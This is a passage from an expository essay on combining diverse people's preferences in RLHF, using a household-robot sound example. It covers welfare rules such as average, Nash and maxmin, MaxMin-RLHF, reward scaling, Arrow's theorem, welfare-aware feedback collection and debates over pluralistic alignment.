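The average picks the bark, because the larger group's enthusiasm outweighs the smaller group's dislike. Maxmin and Nash both pick the beep. If dog lovers made up 80% of users, Nash would switch to the bark, by 6.3 to 5.8, while maxmin would stay with the beep because it ignores group size. The average never picks the beep, and switches from the chime to the bark when dog lovers pass 53% of users. Nash picks the beep when dog lovers make up between 39% and 76%.

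A designer doesn't have to choose among only these three. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats maxmin as the extreme case of a family of rules with an adjustable power p. A standard way to write such a family is

(Σ_g q_g R_g(x)^p)^(1/p)

This rule is the average when p = 1, becomes Nash as p approaches 0, and becomes maxmin as p falls towards −∞. With groups of 80% and 20%, p = −1 gives the beep 5.8 and the bark 3.6, so it still protects the smaller group when Nash no longer does.

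The best-known argument for the average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify averaging users' rewards. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. It also assumes that society treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities.

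Maxmin violates the axioms of expected utility when they are applied to society's preferences. If one person gets 1 from a bark and 0 from a chime, and another gets the reverse, maxmin scores both sounds 0 because each leaves someone with 0. But it scores a coin toss between them 1/2, because each person then expects 1/2. Under expected utility, a society indifferent between the two sounds would value the coin toss the same as either one. A defender of maxmin can reply that the coin toss is better because it gives each person a fair chance.

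### Tossing a coin

Randomising can also beat the compromise option. If the robot barks half the time and chimes half the time, the 70% get 6 on average, exactly what the beep gives them. The 30% get 5.5, slightly more than from the beep. Once the robot can mix sounds in any proportion, none of the three rules uses the beep:

| Rule | Barks | Chimes | Average reward for the 70% | Average reward for the 30% |
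|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 0% | 10 | 1 |
| Nash | 70% | 30% | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Maxmin | 47% | 53% | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Mixing sounds also makes the Nash compromise change less abruptly. With groups of 80% and 20%, the robot barks 84% of the time, whereas a robot limited to one sound would switch from never barking to always barking.

These rewards are averages over many searches. A robot that finds something every day can satisfy each group some of the time, but if the decision happens only once, somebody gets the sound they dislike. Zhong and colleagues describe two equal groups who rank options A, B and C in opposite orders, with rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0. The pooled choices split evenly for every pair, so a single reward model can't be used to identify B as the compromise. The Nash and maxmin rules both select B if the designer has fitted separate rewards for each group and must pick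 one option. But a coin toss between A and C also gives each group 1/2 on average, so to prefer B, the designer has to apply the rule to each outcome before averaging.

### Training for the worst-off group

An RLHF policy already randomises, since it gives each response a probability. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose alongside their impossibility theorem, trains such a policy under the maxmin rule. It first sorts people into groups by expectation-maximisation, much as PREC does but without the leak:

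1. Fix the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the group whose reward best explains that person's choices.
3. Refit each group's reward to its members' choices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

It then trains one policy for all of them:

5. Compute each group's average reward under the current policy, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.
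6. Find the group with the lowest result.
7. Update the policy to increase that group's reward, and return to step 5.

Suppose we ignore the penalty and the robot can only bark or chime. When it barks half the time, the 30% are worse off, at 5.5 against 6 for the 70%, so the next update makes it chime more. When it barks 40% of the time, the 70% are worse off, at 5.2 against 6.4, so the next update makes it bark more. The policy eventually hovers around 47% barks.

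Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on their three pairs of simulated groups. Each cell gives the majority's win rate against the starting model, then the minority's:

| Majority and minority | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert-level replies | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise or informative replies | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
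| Friendly or unfriendly replies | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Compared with a single reward trained on 10:1 data, maxmin raised the minorities' rates by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majorities' rates. However, the paper describes the clustering with users split evenly between the two groups, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, the minorities gained 8, 2 and 3 points, and with only 50 prompts behind each rate, none of these gains is conclusive. The clustering put every user in the right group after four rounds, but it only had to separate two groups with opposite instructions.

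Later work found that MaxMin-RLHF works less well when the worst-off group is also small. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. The two groups came close to parity only when the minority reached about 20%, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used.

### How the designer draws the groups

Maxmin depends heavily on how people are divided into groups. If everyone belongs to one group, and its reward is the average of its members' rewards, maxmin is the same as maximizing the average. If each person is a separate group, the least satisfied person's reward can determine the policy for everyone.

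Suppose one user in a thousand, Fay, gets 3 from the chime and 1 from each of the other sounds. She barely affects the result if she is counted as part of the 30%, but if she is counted as a separate group, the chime becomes the maxmin choice, because its lowest reward is 2 and the beep's is now 1. Each user in the 70% then gets 4 less than they would from the beep, and the average reward falls from 5.7 to 4.4. Under Nash, Fay's weight of 0.001 would give her almost no influence unless she got exactly 0 from a sound, which would reduce that sound's score to zero.

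*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) warns that concentrating on the worst-served group can hurt average performance, and proposes a weighted mixture of the two aims. The original formula combines training losses, but the same idea applied to rewards gives each option a score of

(1 − χ) · average + χ · minimum

With the original groups of 70% and 30%, the bark wins if χ is below 0.29 and the beep wins above that. If Fay is a group of her own, the beep never wins, because it has the same minimum as the bark and a lower average. The bark then wins if χ is below about 0.74, and the chime wins above that. Keeping χ below that value stops Fay from imposing the chime, but it leaves the 30% with the bark.

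No welfare rule determines how to divide people into groups. Zhong and colleagues treat the groups and their weights as choices someone makes outside the algorithm. People also belong to several groups at once. Brodkey and colleagues point out that K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, so twenty yes-or-no traits could require more than a million separate learning problems. Their method avoids this, and the data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But it needs more data as the smallest group shrinks, and it requires knowing each user's groups and serving users differently based on them, which a robot in a shared room can't do.

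### Comparing rewards without a common scale

All these rules combine one group's rewards with another's, but people's choices don't put those rewards on a common scale. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's best policy the same but can change which policy maximizes the sum of everyone's rewards. Someone's fitted rewards may be large because their choices are consistent rather than because their feelings are strong. The zero point of the rewards is also arbitrary, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward.

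The table shows which sound each rule picks if we rescale the rewards of the 30%:

| Rule | Original rewards | Multiplied by 10 | Increased by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Bark | Chime | Bark |
| Maxmin | Beep | Bark | Bark |
| Nash | Beep | Beep | Bark |

The average depends on the size of the units used to measure each group's reward, the Nash solution depends on where the zero point is set, and maxmin depends on both. Scaling up the rewards of the 30% helps them under the average but hurts them under maxmin, because they appear to be more satisfied already.

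This is a practical problem for MaxMin-RLHF because step 6 compares the groups' fitted rewards directly. An arbitrary constant in each reward model could therefore change which group counts as worst off. Measuring each group's gain over the starting policy would cancel the constant, but the groups' rewards could still be in different units. Asking people for ratings instead of choices doesn't solve this either. According to *PEBS*, some annotators compress a 0–100 scale, some stretch it, and some start from a different baseline.

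A designer can impose a common scale by scoring each person's least favourite option 0 and their favourite 1. Nash then picks the beep whatever the group sizes, because the bark and the chime each score 0 for somebody. This scaling treats a mild preference like a strong one. It also depends on which options are included, since adding a siren that one group hates would push that group's other scores close to 1.

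Alamdari and colleagues prefer rules that need no scale. They measure how highly a person ranks a policy by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. One of their rules, the proportional veto core, in effect lets 30% of people rule out the 30% of policies they like least. If the robot can use any mixture of barks and chimes, the 70% who prefer barks rule out every mixture with fewer than 70% barks, and the 30% who prefer chimes rule out every mixture with more. The only policy left is to bark 70% of the time. Finding it doesn't require anyone to say how much they like either sound. In the paper's experiments, a related rule called quantile fairness, which is meant to give everyone a policy that ranks high in their own ordering, looked especially fair.

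### The limits of rankings

Rules that use only rankings avoid the problem of scale but run into Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
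- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always determines the group's ranking.

Majority voting illustrates the difficulty, because it can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three equal groups have the rankings bark–beep–chime, beep–chime–bark and chime–bark–beep. Two thirds of people then prefer the bark to the beep, the beep to the chime, and the chime to the bark, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it violates the second condition, which is why adding near-copies of one option could change the winner under a single reward model.

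*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways around the theorem. One is to use numerical rewards, which brings back the problem of scale. The other is to let each person spread probabilities over the answers, for example 60% on the bark, 30% on the beep and 10% on the chime. The probabilities convey some strength of preference, but they always add up to 100%, so someone who hardly cares has as much to distribute as someone who cares a great deal.

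Randomising helps here too. In the circular example, a policy that plays each sound a third of the time does as well as any alternative in a head-to-head vote, and Nash learning would find it. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the method never ranks the options.

The theorem may also matter less in practice than it seems. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that such guarantees usually concern the worst case and ignore how preferences are distributed in real data, where circles may be rare. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) adds that voters choose from a fixed list, while annotators see only samples from an endless space of responses. It treats conditions like Arrow's and distortion as different ways to judge a method.

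### Choosing the rule openly

A developer who fits a single reward model still makes these choices, because fitting the model also combines people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that this hides the rule for combining them inside a statistical procedure. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should instead use social choice theory to decide which people give feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that methods such as MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning make the rule more explicit, but cautions that some of this work has appeared only in preprints and is not settled practice.

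One objection is that the designer's choice of rule may matter too much. Welfare-based methods reduce the dominance of one group but depend strongly on the welfare function (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*). This is true of the three sounds, but it is also a reason to state the rule. A developer could publish the result under each rule. If the results were the same, the choice of rule would hardly matter, and if they differed, users could see who gained from the rule in use.

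A rule does become easier to exploit when people know how it works. Suppose the robot must pick one sound and everyone knows it uses maxmin. If the 70% claim that the chime and the beep are worth nothing to them, those sounds score 0 and the bark wins with 1. The 70% then get 10 instead of 6, while the 30% drop from 5 to 1. Park and colleagues propose a charge that makes honesty each person's best strategy. Their proof assumes that people care only about this charge and how close the group's decision comes to their own opinion. A company could perhaps deduct the charge from its annotators' pay, but a family sharing a robot is unlikely to agree to pay it.

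## Whose preferences should count, and should preferences decide?

Before applying a welfare rule, a designer has to decide whom to ask, how much weight to give each person, and which of their preferences to accept. Anyone who trains on a dataset of choices makes all three decisions, even without discussing them, by counting only the people who answered, giving more weight to those who answered more often, and accepting every choice as a legitimate preference.

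### Who is in the data

CLEA's feature spaces came from the choices of 25 students. If one student in fifty is a light sleeper, a random sample of 25 has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of including none. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 150 students.

Adding more students would not help a 75-year-old who has trouble hearing high-pitched sounds, because few students have that difficulty. The designer also can't give older people's choices more weight, because the data contains none. The space may still represent pitch by luck, especially if an autoencoder helped to train it, but nobody would know without testing it on older people.

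*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "jury" for the people whose judgements a system should satisfy. A designer can choose a jury that mirrors the population or one that deliberately includes more of certain people. The paper gives the example of online communities where under-represented users face extra harassment, and where a moderation system could follow a jury that includes more of those users.

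*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case about annotators who judge whether text or images are harmful. If most annotators don't notice an antisemitic trope, a model trained on their pooled judgements will probably miss it too. A sample that mirrors the population would not fix this, because the few who recognise the trope would still be outvoted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators the harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it.

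### Whose feedback to collect next

A designer can rarely ask everyone every question, even after choosing the right people. Ding and colleagues propose welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), a method for deciding which real answers to collect when the number is limited. A language model predicts the remaining answers from written profiles. WAPA scores how well the data represent each person by U, one minus the average squared error in that person's labels. A real answer has no error. If the model gives a 0.9 probability that someone will choose a reply, the squared error is 0.01 if they do and 0.81 if they don't.

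WAPA works as follows:

1. For each person and each pair of replies, a small language model estimates the probability p that the person would choose the first reply.
2. Three other language models make their own estimates, which average to μ.
3. The expected error of the small model's guess is s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².
4. WAPA selects the question with the largest gain in estimated welfare, which is roughly (s/M) · w · (U + 0.5)^(ρ−1).
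5. It updates that person's U and repeats steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

M is the number of questions per person, and w is the weight the designer gives that person. People whom the data represent badly get no extra priority when ρ = 1, and more as ρ falls. Ding and colleagues prove that choosing questions one at a time in this way yields the best possible set, provided the estimates are right.

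Suppose the small model gives a probability of 0.9 and the others average 0.3. The expected error is then 0.57. If the small model had given 0.5, the expected error would be 0.25 whatever the others gave. WAPA therefore asks first about cases where the small model is confident and the others disagree, while a method that looks only for uncertainty would start with the case where the small model gave 0.5. However, all four models may share a wrong stereotype. If each gives a probability of 0.9 that Eva will choose a reply she would always reject, the expected error is 0.09 but the true error is 0.81, so WAPA is unlikely to ask her.

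Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on synthetic personas, with the dataset's own labels standing in for human answers. They picked a random 10% of the personas as a priority group and bought answers to 20% of the questions. The table gives the average U, as a percentage, for their African personas:

| How the questions were chosen | All personas | Worst-represented 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
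| No questions, only guesses | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double weight for the priority group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The setting in the bottom row was meant to favour both the priority group and the badly represented, but it left the worst-represented 10% slightly worse off than equal weights did. The two aims compete for the same budget of questions. With ρ = 1, doubling the priority group's weight raised its score by 9 to 10 points across the four main collections of personas. The group then had about 18% of the total weight but received more than a third of the questions. Lowering ρ to −5 gave some of those questions back to everyone else.

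These priorities had little effect on the policies that Ding and colleagues trained. In the two collections where they compared four settings of the weights and ρ, no average score varied by more than 0.13 points on new questions for the same personas. WAPA beat random selection by at least 0.37 points on the same test. Finding the model's mistakes therefore mattered more for the trained policy than deciding whose mistakes to fix first. This might not hold for a real population whose groups differ more sharply than a random tenth of the personas differs from the rest.

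Thirteen people also ranked replies from the trained policies by how well they suited a persona. The policy trained with WAPA came first 27% of the time, compared with 15% for random selection and 38% for a policy trained entirely on correct labels. The raters judged what would suit someone else from a written profile, so their rankings don't measure whether that person would have felt heard.

Ding and colleagues also prove that if the budget is large enough to give every group some minimum level of accuracy, there are weights that achieve this. The proof does not determine what minimum each group deserves, which is a moral question.

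### Three ways to represent disagreement

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of building systems that reflect many people's values instead of one average. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three versions of it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether parents should track their teenager's phone:

- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
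- A steerable model answers from whichever point of view the user specifies, such as that of a civil libertarian.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of people say yes, it says yes in 60% of conversations.

A single reward model can support **Overton pluralism**, because one reply can contain several views and the model only has to score such replies highly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to train one small model to give these replies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that Overton pluralism fits existing practice, since longer replies typically mention a few perspectives already. Sorensen and colleagues are less confident, because people tend to prefer assertive replies and may rate balanced ones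 lower.

**Steerability.** To score steerable answers, a single reward model needs the requested point of view as part of its input. Otherwise it gives a reply the same score whether the user asked for a civil libertarian's answer or a worried parent's. Even with that input, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may respond to the request without representing the view faithfully. For example, it might add a few words about liberty to the answer it would have given anyway.

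**Matching a distribution** is harder. In the earlier example, 60% of users rank three options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and the fitted rewards were 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. If the starting policy picks all three equally often and β = 1, the trained policy picks A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. But A is the favourite of 60% of users, B of 40% and C of nobody. Changing β can't fix this, because B has the highest reward and the trained policy will always pick it most often.

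A designer who knows how often people give each answer could write a suitable reward directly:

R(y) = β log(P(y) / π₀(y))

A single reward can support distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as people do. Suppose the reward for answer y is β log(P(y)/π₀(y)), where P(y) is the share of people who give that answer, π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of giving it, and β is the weight on RLHF's KL penalty. The best policy under RLHF then reproduces P exactly. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons generally doesn't lead to this result. Setting the reward directly requires knowing P, and for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people give each answer.

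Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of people in several countries, using a distance that is zero when two distributions of answers are identical. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 afterwards, and the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The American and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart, so even before alignment the model was further from each country's answers than those answers were from each other. The comparison covers all of alignment training, so we can't tell how much of the change came from a reward model.

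### When people want harmful things

A system that represents people's preferences will also represent some that shouldn't be satisfied. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people want things that harm them, because of addiction or ignorance, and that some want to control other people's private lives or see them suffer. People can also adapt to having little and stop asking for more. Adapted preferences are hard to detect in a dataset because they look like satisfaction. For example, someone with poor eyesight who has only used devices designed for sighted people may not think to ask a robot for clearer sounds.

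Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that such preferences are too common to treat as exceptions. They cite UNICEF's estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A model that matched world opinion would therefore agree with them in about three conversations out of ten.

Sorensen and colleagues accept that designers may exclude answers for reasons such as safety, and may refuse to let users steer a model towards hate speech. But their definition also counts an answer as reasonable if significant parts of the population agree with it, and 30% of adults is a significant part. Only a restriction imposed from above would exclude such an answer, and the definition doesn't specify who should impose one.

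### A floor of fixed norms

Kazeev and Phan would put the restrictions first and state them openly. They want developers to train a system to be competent, which means solving the user's problem as judged by results rather than approval, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Once it meets these requirements, the system should follow local conventions such as date formats, and adapt its advice where people reasonably differ, for example over economic growth and conservation. It should not advise someone on paying a bribe, even where bribes are normal.

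The three limits are constraints, not terms in a reward. If dishonesty only lowered a reply's score, a lie could still score highest by pleasing enough people. A constraint excludes all lies from the options, including well-meant ones, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that a patient keeps taking it. If no reply meets every constraint, the system refuses to answer.

The case for a floor is strongest where people's choices conflict with what they say they want. Kazeev and Phan note that users say they value honesty but reward agreement, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment tended to rate flattering chatbots higher. Kazeev and Phan's evidence about corruption is mixed. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common, but this describes what people see around them,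 which may not be what they want. A more relevant finding is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe is never justifiable.

Someone has to set the floor, and critics can say that this floor reflects modern Western values. Kazeev and Phan concede that it belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against the model's own estimates, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They also propose publishing each version of the floor with reasons, so that the people it affects can challenge it.

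This reply is convincing for accuracy but weaker elsewhere. Judging competence by results requires choosing which results matter, and Kazeev and Phan base that choice on the user's goals. The floor also does not exclude some of the cases that motivate it. Hitting a child at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions. An accurate assistant would explain the harm hitting does, but none of the four norms stops it from helping a parent who still wants to go ahead. Kazeev and Phan say that safety limits on lawful but harmful replies would remain, but those limits need a further principle about how to treat children, and people disagree about that too.

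### Principles that people could accept for different reasons

Gabriel starts from this disagreement and argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they could not convince everybody of it, and building it into powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. He therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, and considers three.

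People might already agree on some principles for different reasons. Many support human rights, some because they think life is sacred and others because rights reduce suffering. But rights against being harmed, which have wide support, give little guidance on what a system should aim for. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, though the meaning of these terms varied between documents. The largest share of the documents came from companies, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were under-represented, so this consensus comes from an unrepresentative sample, as does a feature space learned from students.

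Alternatively, we could ask what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows who they will be. Gabriel thinks people there would want safe systems and probably some human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. A student behind the veil would want the household robot to work for people with poor eyesight, in case she turned out to be one of them. This approach protects Eva even if she never took part in a study, but only if somebody thinks to consider her needs.

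People could also vote on the principles after public discussion, which would give the result a legitimacy that a thought experiment lacks. But someone must first decide who votes and how. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes the related point that principles are legitimate only if the people they affect already have a recognised right to speak about them. Gabriel admits that this could lead to an endless regress, with each procedure needing another to justify it. He answers that no voting system is perfect, but public debate can still expose weaknesses in particular proposals and build support for better ones.

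### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether a system should try to match preferences. They point out that annotators in RLHF usually don't report their own wishes. When asked which reply is more helpful, they judge both replies against a standard of helpfulness, so their choices are evidence about the standard. A reward model is still suitable for narrow tasks where people can easily weigh one aim against another, such as buying groceries. Choosing sounds for a robot seems to be such a task.

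A general assistant has a wider role, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want it to meet the standards of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, and respect other people's interests. They propose that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate these standards, which can differ between systems. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Copyright holders, a small minority, would lose under most ways of pooling preferences, but a negotiated standard could give them a veto.

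Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly form their preferences while using a system, which is another reason not to treat those preferences as final. Even the wording of a question can affect what people prefer. They like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. Exploratory actions may have a similar effect. Someone who tries a few barks out of curiosity may come to want a dog-like robot, and the options offered would then have helped create the preference that CLEA learned from. This hardly matters for a bark, but it could for a chatbot that someone relies on for emotional support. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how systems change people's preferences, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and aren't manipulated into them.

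Kazeev and Phan object that negotiation can approve bad norms if the people negotiating hold them. A group that accepts bribery may agree on a standard that permits it. The copyright example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggests a possible reply. Its veto rests on the idea that a person can reasonably reject a rule that ignores their claims. On that view, a majority can't justify harming someone just by agreeing to it. But the person harmed must have a say in the negotiation, and some people, such as children, would need someone to speak for them.

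### Conflicts that personal rewards leave open

These arguments can still apply even when each user has a personal reward, because what a system does for one person often affects others. If two neighbours each ask a chatbot about their dispute over a fence, and each gets the answer they like best, both may become more certain they are right and less willing to compromise.

Personal rewards could also isolate people from each other's views. If supporters and opponents of a new wind farm each read only the arguments they already favour, they will have less in common to discuss when they meet. Kirk and colleagues' test could not have detected either problem, because participants rated only their own conversations.

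Defenders of personalisation can answer by limiting what it covers. Sorensen and colleagues favour customisation within guardrails, and Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they wish unless they harm others. A personal reward could then decide the tone and length of replies, while shared rules governed anything that affects other people. On disputed public questions, the chatbot could give everyone an Overton-pluralistic reply. Deciding which matters are private still takes judgement. A bark affects only Anna while she lives alone, but it also affects Ben once he moves in, and a reward fitted only to Anna's choices will not reflect that change.
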